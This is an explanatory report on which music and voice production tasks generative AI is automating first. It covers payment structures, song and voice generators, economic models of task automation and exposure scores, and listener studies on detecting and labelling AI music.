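# Which tasks in music and media production generative AI is automating first

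## The work of making music and media, and the tools that can now do parts of it

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from a description or an example. It can write and perform a song, read a script aloud or supply background music for a video, for a few dollars a month and sometimes for free. A common claim is that these tools replace routine production first (jingles, stock music, samples, voice-over) and reach well-known creative roles later, if at all. Testing this claim requires some knowledge of how the work is divided and how the people who do it are paid, because musicians and voice actors sell much of their work uncredited.

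### Music work

Making a recorded song involves a series of tasks, a task being one piece of work within a job. Someone writes the melody, chords and words. An arranger decides which instruments play what, and a copyist writes out the parts if there is an orchestra. The producer, who runs the recording, may bring in a singer for a guide vocal, a temporary performance that shows the named artist how the song should go. Session players, who work by the day or by the song, record the instruments. Samples, which are short recorded sounds or loops, come from a commercial library or an old record. A mixing engineer balances the separate recordings of voices and instruments, called stems, and a mastering engineer sets the loudness and tone of the finished track. On a small budget, one person does all of this at home.

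The same skills go into different products. The public knows about songs made for release. A jingle is a short piece of music for an advertisement. Stock music, also called library or production music, consists of ready-made tracks that a catalogue licenses for videos, advertisements and broadcasts. A score follows the scenes of a film or the play of a game. Many people in music work out of the audience's sight. A chart of the profession from Queen Mary University of London lists session musicians, home recording artists, producers and engineers under recording. Under music creation, it lists songwriters, arrangers, copyists, orchestrators, and composers for adverts, games, film and fashion.

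The claim depends on a distinction between routine production work and headline roles, which can both go into the same product. Routine production work answers a brief for some practical use. The buyer wants something adequate, and the maker usually goes uncredited. A headline role is a credited one whose value depends on who fills it, such as a named recording artist, a lead actor or a film composer. The guitarist on a star's album does routine work on a headline product. If the producer uses AI to generate the guitar part on the next album, a routine task has been automated, but the star is still the credited artist.

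### Voice work

The best-known voice work is lead parts in animated films and audiobooks read by celebrities. Less famous work includes radio and television advertisements, corporate narration (product videos, safety films, telephone menus), e-learning courses and most audiobooks. In dubbing, actors re-voice a film or series in another language, in time with the picture. A recording session for a game may consist of several hundred short lines, some of them only the grunts of a character being hit.

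A scratch track is a temporary recording of voice or music that a team uses while making a film or an advertisement and replaces before release. Animators need a voice to time their drawings to, and an advertising agency may want to play its client a rough version before anyone books the real actor. Narrators also earn money from pick-ups, which are short return sessions to fix a line after the client has changed a price or a product name.

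### Who pays, and how

Money reaches all these people as a flat fee, a licence fee or a royalty, and often as some mixture. A flat fee buys the work once. A licence fee buys permission to use something that already exists; a sync licence, for example, is permission, usually paid for, to set a piece of music to moving pictures. A royalty is a small payment each time somebody plays, sells or broadcasts the work. Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music*, from the American broadcaster NPR, traces the system to a simple rule that held for most of the last century: if you want to use someone else's work, you ask permission and you pay. Customs differ by country and by contract, but these are common arrangements:

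| Work | Who pays | Usual form of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Released songs (artist, songwriter) | Listeners and advertisers, by way of streaming services, labels and publishers | Royalties, often after an advance |
| Session playing, guide vocals, mixing, mastering | Artist, producer or label | Flat fee per session, day or song |
| Samples | Producers, by way of a sample library | Flat fee to the maker, or a small share per download; a licence for a piece of an existing record |
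| Jingles | Advertiser or its agency | Flat fee; under some union contracts, more money while the advertisement runs |
| Stock music | Video makers, broadcasters and advertisers, by way of a catalogue | Share of licence or subscription income, or a one-off purchase; royalties on broadcast |
| Film and game scores | Film producer or game studio | Flat fee; royalties when a film airs on television, seldom for games |
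| Voice for advertisements | Advertiser or its agency | Session fee, plus a usage fee that depends on where and how long the advertisement runs |
| Corporate and e-learning narration | The company, or the firm that makes its courses | Flat fee by the word, minute or hour |
| Audiobooks | Publisher or author | Fee per finished hour, or a share of sales |
| Dubbing and games | Dubbing or game studio | Fee per session, hour or line |
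| Scratch tracks | Production company or agency | Small flat fee, or nothing when a colleague reads the lines |

Few people earn their living from only one row of that table. An imaginary guitarist with a studio in her spare room might play on two albums a year for flat fees, place a dozen tracks a month with a stock catalogue, write a jingle when a local agency calls, teach on Thursdays, and release her own songs, which earn almost nothing. Each source of income is irregular. A session pays once, while stock tracks bring in small sums for years. She can do all of this work with the same instrument and room, so she has good reason to take whatever comes. If the stock income dried up, a census would still count her as a musician. But she may have been using that income to pay for her own records, in which case a loss of routine work today could mean fewer headline artists in later years.

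The form of payment also changes what a loss looks like. With a flat fee the agency simply doesn't call. With streaming royalties the musician keeps all her work and earns a bit less from it, since the services pay everyone out of one pool. As Planet Money explains it, a service takes its subscription revenue and divides a portion of it across all the plays of all the music on the platform. Call that portion R, the plays of human-made tracks H and the plays of AI tracks A. The makers of the human tracks then receive

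R × H / (H + A)

and if AI tracks draw 5 plays in every 100, human musicians share 95% of the money. Krystle Delgado, an entertainment lawyer who is co-leading a class action against the song generators Suno and Udio, told Planet Money that sheer numbers would eventually drown out human-made music. The formula supports her only in part. AI tracks do now make up as much as half of a peak day's uploads to the streaming service Deezer, but a track that no person or bot ever plays adds nothing to A.

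AI has also raised the possibility of paying musicians when their recordings are used for training. In June the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner, alleging that the labels had licensed its members' recordings for AI use without paying or crediting the players. The labels say their existing agreement with the union does not cover AI compensation. A session player who took a flat fee years ago may be owed none of the new money her recording earns.

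### What the tools take in and put out

Suno, the best-known song generator, released its current models on 9 September 2026. Paying subscribers get v6, the main model, and v6-wild, a less predictable one; anyone can use the faster v6-mini. According to Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026), a user can start from text, a voice memo or other audio, an image or a video, and the model generates a full track, including the vocals. It can also work on parts of songs. A user can ask in plain words for a gospel choir on the chorus and keep everything else, change a single word of the lyric, combine the vocals of one song with the drums of another, or pick out a riff at a given second, isolate the guitar and build a beat around it. These examples come from Suno's own promotional material, which gives no indication of how many attempts a usable result takes.

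Commercially licensed AI music costs very little. Jazz in Europe's *AI in Music*, an opinion column from August 2026, reports that from September a Suno subscriber on the $8 to $10 monthly plan can download 20 songs a month with commercial rights, and one on the $24 to $30 plan can download 60. Anyone who uses the full allowance pays 40 to 50 cents a track. Free accounts get seven downloads in total. Generating and listening inside Suno remain unlimited, and customers of Suno Studio, the company's production software, have no download cap. Suno presents the limit as a defence against mass exports of low-effort music, which the columnist finds hard to believe given the exemption for Studio. The exemption matters for professional use because the people most likely to make tracks for a living can download as many as they like.

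ElevenMusic comes from ElevenLabs, a company that became known for synthetic voices. Roques (2026), in *Download ElevenMusic (free) for iOS and Web App*, writes that it generates melody, instruments, vocals and mix within seconds from one written prompt giving the genre, mood, tempo or language. Roques lists video editors, content creators and artists who want original music without booking studio time among the intended users, a group much like the people who now license stock music.

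Udio can also generate complete songs, but that doesn't necessarily make it a threat to jingle writers, because users can't download the songs to put under an advertisement. Udio stopped downloads after it settled a copyright suit with Universal Music Group (UMG) in October 2025, according to RouteNote's *Udio stops user downloads after UMG deal*. Its next product, which it plans to call Starstruck, is meant for fans rather than production work. It is a subscription service for making remixes, trained on licensed music, which the company expected to launch later in 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*.

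Other tools each do one narrow job. Sample generators make a drum loop or a synthesiser phrase from a description. Stem tools split a finished recording into voice, drums and bass, or generate a new part to go with existing ones. Automatic mixing and mastering services take in rough tracks and return a polished one. The Queen Mary University of London chart of uses includes extracting components from a reference track for use in a new one, turning audio into written notation, and making cheap mock-ups, which let a composer play a client something like the finished piece before paying an orchestra.

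Text-to-speech software turns a script into synthetic speech, using either a stock voice from the vendor or, with voice cloning, a copy of a particular person's voice. A minute or so of clean speech can be enough for a rough copy, and longer recordings give a closer one. After that, changing a line only requires typing the new words, which reduces the need for pick-up sessions, where a speaker returns to re-record lines. Some systems also translate a recording and keep the original speaker's voice in the new language, which is the main task in dubbing.

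For a stock track or a training video, one prompt can replace the whole production process, and the composer, player and engineer all lose the sale. For a released song or a film, someone is more likely to use a generative tool for a single step, such as the guide vocal, the loop or the mock-up. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, thinks the new v6 features are better suited to people who already make music than to people playing around for fun. If so, Suno's latest model is as much a producer's assistant as a replacement for one, though a producer who isolates a guitar from an existing recording may also stop hiring guitarists.

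Rights holders are suing some music generator companies and signing deals with others. In late 2025, Universal settled with Udio, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno. Warner, BMG and the distributor Believe then helped develop Suno's v6 models, although Suno has not disclosed what it trained them on. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno and argue that v6 also relies on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Their first case covers 560 recordings and their second more than 60,000. Suno's defence is fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. Motions that could decide the first case are due in June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), so a ruling much before then is unlikely. In Germany, a Munich court ruled against Suno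 on 31 July 2026 in a suit by the collecting society GEMA. Suno can appeal, and the court has yet to set damages, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*.

### What would count for the claim, and against it

Displacement happens when a buyer uses an AI tool for a task they would otherwise have paid a person to do. Augmentation happens when a person keeps the task and uses a tool to do it faster or better. Displacement is hard to measure because it depends on what the buyer would have done without the tool. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said in February that the company had passed two million paid subscribers, but that figure doesn't measure lost commissions. Some subscribers, such as someone making a birthday song for a niece, would never have hired a composer, while others, such as a marketing manager making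 a jingle, quite possibly would have.

A tool can affect paid work in several ways that are easy to confuse. A narrator who records e-learning courses for ten clients, for example, loses a task if one client starts generating corrections with a synthetic voice but still books her for the main recording. If enough clients drop her completely, she loses her job, or the self-employed equivalent. Another client might keep her but cut her rate by a third because it now has a cheap alternative. She might also buy software that cleans up her recordings and lets her finish three courses in the time two used to take. This helps her if clients want more courses, but if demand stays the same, two narrators can do the work of three, and augmenting those two puts the third out of work. Employment statistics will show a closed staff post, but they will mostly miss the lost task and the lower rate, and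 may miss the losses of a self-employed narrator who carries on with four clients.

Generative AI may be replacing people first in stock music, jingles and plain narration, because buyers who only need something adequate save money by switching and give up little. Good evidence for this would be that these buyers switched away from human work sooner, and in larger numbers, than buyers of named artists and composers did, and that they did so after the tools became usable.

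Several findings would count against it. Credited performers might lose work as early as anonymous ones, for instance because a cloned famous voice is worth more than a cloned unknown one. Routine buyers might try the tools and go back to people. Legal worries could drive them back even where the music is good enough. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* reports that simple prompts got Suno to return music barely distinguishable from "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5", a risk an advertiser would want to avoid in a national campaign. Routine work might also be shrinking no faster than similar work that the tools cannot do.

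Software was also replacing this kind of work long before generative AI. The risks on the Queen Mary chart include the notation program Sibelius putting copyists out of jobs and sampled orchestras reducing the need for session players. If a type of work has been declining for twenty years, its continued decline is little evidence of Suno's effect.

The second half of the claim, that famous people will be replaced "later, if at all", is harder to test because almost anything that happens to them in the next few years would fit it, unless they are replaced first. Many in those roles seem untroubled. Tiffany Red, a Grammy-winning songwriter, told Planet Money that she knows no songwriter "worth their salt" who fears that AI will take their job. Her complaint is about money. If a label settles with an AI company over a catalogue that includes a song she wrote, she wants to know what percentage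 she will get.

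## What economic theory predicts about which tasks go first

Economic theory mostly supports the idea that routine production is automated first. The prediction comes from a simple comparison of costs to the buyer of music or voice work, but the result depends on a few quantities that are hard to measure. The prediction is also weaker when one tool can do a whole production at once, as song generators now can.

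### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually analyse automation with the task-based model. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives a standard version. In this model, making any product takes a range of tasks, and firms assign each task to either labour or capital, which includes software.

The model breaks the production of a stock music track into tasks: composing, arranging, performing the parts and mixing. Machines can do some of these tasks, and automation means that a new technology has increased the number they can do. When either a person or a machine could do a task to the standard the firm needs, the firm compares their costs. If an engineer charges $50 an hour and cleans up two recordings in that time, each costs $25. If software costs $30 a month and cleans up 60 recordings in that time equally well, each costs 50 cents, and the firm buys the software.

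People lose the tasks that move to machines, but cheaper production can raise demand for the tasks they keep, and new tasks can appear that people do better than machines. In music, these might include picking one usable track out of forty generated ones, or checking that a track doesn't copy a known song. A job disappears only when too few of its tasks remain for anyone to make a living from them.

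The calculation works for cleaning up recordings because most clients agree on what a clean recording is. They agree much less on how good a piece of music has to be, so for creative work it helps to put a price on quality.

### When a buyer switches

A buyer gains from switching to an AI tool when the money saved exceeds the value of the quality lost:

P(person) − P(tool) > V(person) − V(tool)

P is the full cost of getting the work, including the buyer's own time, and V is what the finished work is worth to them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models the same kind of decision more formally, with an organisation assigning a task to a human or an AI under set conditions of cost and risk. Like the buyer's rule, it leaves out what happens to jobs afterwards.

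The figures below are invented.

| | Training-video soundtrack | Theme for a big film | Theme for a small film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer's price | $400 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of using the tool, with staff time | $50 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Money saved | $350 | $195,000 | $19,000 |
| Value of the quality lost | $60 | $600,000 | $20,000 |
| Better choice | Tool | Composer | Composer, barely |

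A company's employees have to watch a training video whatever it sounds like, so better music is worth very little to the company. The producer of a big film expects to earn $60 million and thinks a weaker theme would cost 1% of that, or $600,000. The producer of a small film expects to earn $2 million and also thinks a weaker theme would cost 1%, which is $20,000.

In this example, the generated music could be equally mediocre in all three cases. The composer keeps the big film because a lot of money depends on the theme, and the composer's fee is a small part of that money. This is only roughly the difference between routine production work and headline roles, because the small film also has a credited composer, and a slightly better generator would be enough to change the producer's mind.

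The big film's producer should switch to AI once the expected loss falls below $195,000, about a third of one per cent of the film's $60 million earnings. Nobody can measure a theme's effect on earnings that precisely, so a cautious producer will probably keep the composer, partly out of habit.

Further price cuts can do little to change these decisions, because generated tracks already cost so little that buyers save almost the composer's whole fee, less the time somebody spends prompting and listening. Whether the tools improve now matters more. If they do, buyers with less at stake should switch first, and whether and when buyers with more at stake follow depends on how far the quality gap closes.

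### From a lost task to lost income

How much a musician loses depends on how much of her income came from the task:

share of income lost = share of income from the task × fraction of that work lost

Suppose a composer makes $40,000 a year, 70% of it from stock music and the rest from teaching. If stock catalogues lose 40% of their business to generators and her stock music income falls by the same share, she loses 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of her total income, or $11,200. A touring artist who also makes $40,000, but gets 5% of it from stock music and nearly all the rest from concerts, would lose 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, or $800.

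These figures hold only if the remaining work pays as well as before. If catalogues also cut their rates by a quarter, the composer keeps 60% of her stock sales at 75% of the old rate, or 45% of her stock income, and her total income falls by 0.7 × 0.55 = 38.5%. Fixed costs make the loss a larger share of her take-home income. If she spends $15,000 a year on a studio and equipment, the original loss of $11,200 is 45% of the $25,000 she used to take home.

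However, she gets some hours back and may fill them with more teaching. The formula gives her loss before she adjusts. Someone with few other skills to sell may lose just as much afterwards.

The tasks automated first may not be the ones whose automation costs workers the most income. A production company could automate every scratch track it makes and hardly reduce anyone's income, since a colleague often reads them for no extra pay.

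### What could change the order

When work gets cheaper, people may buy more of it, an effect known as demand expansion. Suppose a composer sells 100 tracks a year at $200 each, then uses AI tools to work faster and halves her price. She now needs to sell 200 tracks to earn the same $20,000, so she earns more only if her sales more than double. Stock music sales may or may not grow that much. A video maker who needs one track won't buy three just because they are cheap, but small businesses that used to post silent videos might start paying for music.

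Higher demand for music helps composers only if people still do the composing. If the new customers use a generator instead, the benefit goes to people doing related tasks, such as the editors who cut the extra videos. Making music cheaper to produce also doesn't guarantee that anyone wants it. According to Barmack's *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (2026), about a third of new music uploads are synthetic, but they get less than 0.5% of listening.

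Buyers also pay for a known name. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes research in which consumers preferred AI-generated music until they learned where it came from. The maker's identity is then part of V in the buyer's rule, even if the sound is identical. This protects a recording artist whose fans care who is singing, but it does little for the composer of a training-video soundtrack, because the employees watching don't ask who wrote the music.

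Legal risk affects routine work unevenly. A buyer can add it to the rule as the probability of a claim multiplied by its cost. An advertiser might have a choice between paying a composer $5,000 for a national jingle and spending $200 on a generated one. The generated jingle saves $4,800 and is nearly as good, with the lost quality worth only $1,000. But if there is a 2% chance that it resembles a protected song, and pulling the campaign would cost $500,000, the expected legal cost is $10,000 and the composer keeps the job. The company with the training video might face a 0.1% chance of a $20,000 claim, an expected cost of $20. On these numbers, stock music for internal videos is automated well before national jingles, although both are routine production work.

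Real buyers can't estimate that probability with any confidence because, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *What's a Credit Worth?*, companies rarely disclose where the training data for generative music comes from. Licensing deals like the ones behind Suno's latest models could reduce the risk, but they may speed up displacement. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a generator improves as more catalogues join it, and its output then competes with the work musicians distribute independently, even if those musicians refuse to license.

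Checking takes time too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) assume in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that a worker spends time t prompting the AI and checking its output, that each attempt succeeds with probability q, and that the worker repeats this until one succeeds. The expected time is t/q. If one attempt at a soundtrack takes five minutes and one in four is usable, the job takes 20 minutes on average. A ten-hour audiobook takes longer to check because somebody has to listen to all of it. Publishers already do this for human narrators, so the extra time comes only from additional errors and repeats. If nobody at a company speaks the language of a dub, the company has to hire a checker or trust the result.

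Some work, such as that of a wedding band, stage actor or choreographer, requires physical presence, which software can't supply. But physical skill alone doesn't protect work from automation. A session guitarist uses her hands as much as a touring guitarist does, yet the producer who hires her wants only the recording, which generative AI can make.

### Why composers and expensive experts might go early

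The argument so far treats each task separately, but a buyer who uses a song generator makes one decision that covers writing, singing and mixing.

Demirer and colleagues explain why this matters. In their model, production is a sequence of steps. When AI does several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, a person checks only the output at the end. If the chain runs from step l to step r, its expected cost is

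t(r) / (q(l) × … × q(r))

where t(r) is the time to prompt and check one attempt, and each q is the probability that the AI gets that step right. A longer chain fails more often, but it needs no more checking per attempt.

Their worked example has three steps, with costs in units of a worker's time:

| Step | Cost if a person does it | Cost of one AI attempt, with checking | Chance the AI succeeds | Expected cost of AI on this step alone |
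|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, steps 1 and 2 are cheaper with a person and step 3 is cheaper with AI, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If the AI does all three steps with a single check at the end, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The AI therefore takes over step 2, even though it fails at that step 70% of the time and a person could do it for half the cost.

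In a musical version, the steps might be arranging, then singing, then mixing. Even if a person still sings better and more reliably than the software, a buyer of background music who generates the whole track won't hire a singer, because that would mean extracting the other parts, booking a session and checking everything again.

Composing may be automated before mixing, although judging task by task would have suggested the reverse, since automatic mastering was on sale years before software could generate a convincing song. A generator produces a whole track, so when a customer uses one for background music, the composer and the mixing engineer both lose the sale. The engineer still has work on recordings that bands have already written and played. A producer who wants to improve a generated track before releasing it may also have a person mix it.

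The same model gives a reason why film composers might be replaced later than stock composers. Another of the paper's examples has a workflow with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI and costs 28. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both, the work is checked once, and the cost drops to about 24. A film score looks like the alternating case. The composer sketches something, the director asks for changes, the editor recuts the scene, and the composer starts again. A stock track has no director to interrupt the sequence of steps.

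Demirer and colleagues found some evidence for chaining in real work. They combined ratings of what AI can do with records of which tasks people give to Anthropic's AI. The steps that AI performs sit next to each other far more often than expected by chance. When two workflows have the same share of steps suited to AI, people give less of the work to AI in the one where those steps are more scattered. The data cover general occupations and business processes, not music production specifically, so they support the general mechanism more than any forecast about composers. For the occupations, a language model had to put the tasks in order.

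In this model, change can also come suddenly. Small improvements in AI may make no difference for some time, until the tool becomes reliable enough to make automating a longer chain of steps worthwhile, and then several steps are automated at once. A few years with little automation of film composers' work would therefore be weak evidence that their work is safe.

Price is another reason to doubt that expert work will be automated last. When a tool costs almost nothing, replacing someone saves nearly their whole fee, and experts charge the most. Suppose an advertising agency can buy a jingle worth $10,000 to it from a top composer for $8,000, or one worth $3,000 from an average composer for $1,500. It hires the top composer, for a gain of $2,000 rather than $1,500. If a generator then offers a jingle worth $6,000 for $200, the agency switches because its gain rises to $5,800. The top composer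 loses an $8,000 job that the average composer wasn't getting anyway.

This has already happened on one large freelance platform, where experienced and higher-priced freelancers lost more work than others after generative AI arrived, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. In the jingle example, the experts at risk are those whose clients pay only for skill. An orchestrator or a first-call session player may charge a lot but be unknown to the public, so if the tools get close to that level of skill, they could lose work before a less skilled singer with loyal fans does.

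### What exposure scores measure

Many predictions about which jobs AI will affect use exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. One widely used set comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper that appeared in the journal *Science* in 2024. They started from O*NET, a US database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human annotators, and separately the AI model GPT-4, then labelled tasks by what a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) could do for a worker of average skill:

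- E0, no exposure: the model can't halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. Tasks that need a lot of in-person interaction go here.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone can at least halve the time at equal quality.
- E2, exposure through other software: the model alone can't do this, but additional software built on it could. The researchers counted tools that create or edit images here as well.

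Their main measure gives full weight to the share of tasks in E1 and half weight to the share in E2:

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, five in E1, four in E2 and one in E0, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. An occupation with seven tasks in E1 and three in E0 also scores 0.7. Some of the calculations give tasks that O*NET lists as core twice the weight of supplementary ones.

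*AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, an article by Makridis for the polling company Gallup, gives music directors and composers a score of about 0.70, special effects artists and animators about 0.54, disc jockeys and art directors about 0.50, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. At first sight, these scores suggest that composers should be the first to lose their work and that actors are fairly safe.

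However, the scores have little to do with audio tools. The annotators' instructions describe a model that takes in and produces text and a separate system that can view and create images, but no system that can sing, play an instrument or read a script aloud. The paper's broader definition of software built on language models could include other kinds of generative AI, but none of the examples the annotators saw involved generating music or speech. The score of 0.18 for actors therefore hardly accounts for synthetic voices, which could do much of the work of an actor who mostly narrates training courses.

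The composers' high score has the same problem. Singulariki's *Create musical compositions, arrangements or scores* (2026), a web page compiled from public datasets, lists composing songs, arranging music to fit a style and copying out parts for performers as directly exposed to a language model. A chatbot can help a composer by suggesting lyrics and chords, and music notation can be written as text. But Suno produces a finished recording, which lets a client avoid hiring a composer. The labels don't capture that effect because they are based on whether a tool halves the composer's time.

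The rubric's definition of equal quality also leaves out how much lower quality matters to the buyer. The rubric treats quality as equal if the person receiving the work "would not notice or care" that a language model helped. In the buyer's rule, how much lower quality matters is what separates the training video from the film theme. Annotators labelled "compose songs" once, without knowing whether the song was for a lift or a stadium tour.

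Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them, or predict when anyone will adopt the tools. They also note that their annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and that treating every task as equally important gave some odd results, including a fairly high score for barbers. Makridis, who uses the measure to study artists' pay, describes it as a ranking of how strongly AI could reshape occupations, not an automation rate (*Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, 2026).

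Other measures produce different results. The UN's International Labour Organization scored musicians, singers and composers at 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 in its 2025 study, according to Singulariki's *Musicians, Singers and Composers*, only slightly above the middle of the 427 occupations it ranked. The two scales work differently, and the lower figure includes performers, so the gap isn't simply a disagreement about composers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compares five measures, three that estimate potential exposure and two based on observed AI use. Observed use is more relevant to which tasks AI is already automating, but records of chatbot use would miss a marketing manager who makes a jingle in Suno.

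It would be hard to test the claim about routine work even with a score that included audio tools, because the score would still give one number to a whole occupation. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticises existing indices for treating every job in an occupation as the same bundle of tasks. The 0.70 applies equally to a writer of supermarket jingles, a film composer and an orchestra conductor.

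## Whether listeners notice and care: blind tests, labelling experiments and streaming records

Under the buyer's rule, a composer keeps the job if generated music would be worth much less to the buyer, which often depends on listeners. Some listeners may hear that a track was generated, while others can't tell but lose interest once told. Researchers have tested both effects, and streaming services have records of what people play.

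### Telling the difference by ear

The most quoted figure comes from Deezer, which hired the research firm Ipsos to test 9,000 adults online in October 2025 across the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Each person heard three tracks and had to say whether each was fully AI-generated, meaning both the music and the vocals. Two were, and 97% of people failed the test, according to Deezer (2025).

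O'Brien, in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, points out that anyone who got even one track wrong counted as a failure. Random guessing would get all three tracks right 12.5% of the time, so a pass rate of 3% is worse than chance. Perhaps many people relied on the same misleading cues, though a "don't know" option would also have lowered the rate. The clips were all rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). The 97% figure is therefore good evidence about these three clips but weaker evidence about music in general.

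*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled test. The researchers paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit up to February 2025 with songs by independent artists from a 2019 collection, which predates Suno. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, but listeners could answer that AI had made the first song, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't tell. The last pair, included to catch inattentive listeners, set the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony against a generated song that begins by announcing it isn't human. Of the 653 people who logged in, the researchers kept the 308 who recognised the Beethoven, judged that pair correctly and had never heard any of the other songs.

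Listeners picked one song as the AI song in 57% of their answers, and 60% of those picks were right, so about 34% of all answers were correct. When the researchers paired songs at random, 53% of picks were right, which is statistically no better than guessing. The figure rose to 66% when the two songs closely resembled each other, and to 75% when they also had lyrics. Listeners often mentioned the vocals in their comments. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who already knew about AI music.

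Fans seldom compare two similar songs side by side, but an advertising agency does nearly that when it chooses between tracks for a brief. Professional buyers are therefore probably better placed than the public to notice a generated track, if they care. They may find it harder now than the listeners in the test did, because Suno's current models are more than eighteen months newer than any song tested.

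Background music usually has a purpose, such as calming people in a waiting room, and it could fail at that even if nobody can tell whether a person or AI made it. *Exploring listeners' perceptions of AI-generated and human-composed music for functional emotional applications* (2025) reports an experiment in which 152 people heard four one-minute instrumental clips, two by people and two by AI, meant to be either calming or upbeat. The human music was better at producing the intended mood, even when listeners said they preferred the AI music, according to MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say*. With only four clips, the result could depend on which human tracks the researchers chose. One of the researchers works for a company that makes music for the wellness business.

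Results for music set to videos are more even. *Scientists discover our bodies react differently to AI-generated music* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI music gave viewers similar feelings to human music but different bodily responses, which the researchers linked to attention and arousal. That difference might matter to an advertiser, who pays for attention, but probably not to the maker of a training video.

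### What a label changes

*When Music is Made by AI*, a working paper by Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), reports three studies with German-speaking participants. The results vary more than ProMarket's summary suggests, in which consumers prefer AI music until they learn what it is. Surveys of 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021 found no clear rejection of AI-composed music. A 2024 experiment played electronic dance music to 425 people and varied whether they knew that AI had made it. Knowing didn't lower their ratings, with or without vocals.

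The drop appeared in a larger experiment the same year, with 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music. Some songs were by people and some by AI, and only some listeners were told which. Those who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay as much for them as for human ones. Those who were told were less interested in hearing the AI songs again and would pay less for them. ProMarket reports that pop listeners accounted for most of the effect. One possible reason is that pop fans follow particular singers, while dance music listeners care more about the beat.

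Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, tested whether people imagine a story while they listen to instrumental music. They first played six pieces, all composed by people, to 99 American adults who believed that a computer might have composed some of them. The more strongly a listener suspected a computer, the less likely they were to imagine a story. But the cause could run the other way, since someone who imagines a vivid story may conclude that a person wrote the music.

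Wu and Holmes played eight clips to 300 people. Four were by Beethoven, Ketelbey, Mozart and Ravel, and the AI program AIVA had generated the other four using those pieces as models. Each clip played with an on-screen label, either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", which was not always true. People imagined a story for 57% of the clips labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI. They also found clips with the human label more engaging, rating them 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.23 for the AI label. Whether a human or AIVA had actually composed the clip made no reliable difference.

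The gap of 0.19 points is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much ratings vary. In two earlier experiments, Wu and Holmes described the supposed composer at length instead of using a bare label. Most of the differences were too small to rule out chance, though those experiments used few people or few pieces. They attribute the gap to listeners assuming that an AI isn't trying to express anything. The data fit this explanation, but the analysis was exploratory.

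Beliefs about who is playing can also change what people think they hear. In *AI performer bias* (Ansani et al., 2024), listeners compared two renditions they believed came from different performers and described differences in rhythm, dynamics and dissonance that weren't there.

The bias isn't universal. In *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias*, Hedrih (2025) reports on a Singapore study in which every pop song was AI-generated but some were labelled as human-made. Listeners rated the songs labelled as AI higher for happiness, interest, awe and energy. This is hard to reconcile with the German pop listeners' responses, although feeling happy during a song is different from being willing to pay for it.

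What people say about AI work may also differ from what they do. Abel and Johnson found in an experiment that readers rated a short story lower when it had an AI label, but gave up just as much money and working time to finish it. Afterwards, almost 40% said they would have paid less for an AI story. If music listeners behave the same way, surveys of attitudes will overstate how much an AI label reduces demand for a track.

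Attitudes to AI music have nonetheless become more negative. Net interest in it fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% that November, according to data from the research company Luminate reported in Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. About a third of people were indifferent. In a follow-up survey by Deezer and Ipsos of another 9,000 people in the same eight countries, published in November 2026, 80% wanted labels on AI music and 60% wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the major charts (Deezer, 2026).

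### Why a label protects the singer more than the stock composer

An AI label can cost a buyer money only if the audience learns where the music came from and then pays less, listens less or complains. This is a serious risk for a named singer, because her income comes from her fans' streams and ticket purchases. Luminate's respondents were especially negative about new AI songs in the style of an existing artist.

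The training-video soundtrack carries hardly any such risk, because its audience doesn't ask who wrote it. This is an inference from how the label works, since none of these experiments tested buyers of background music. A consumer brand that fears bad publicity might behave more like the singer.

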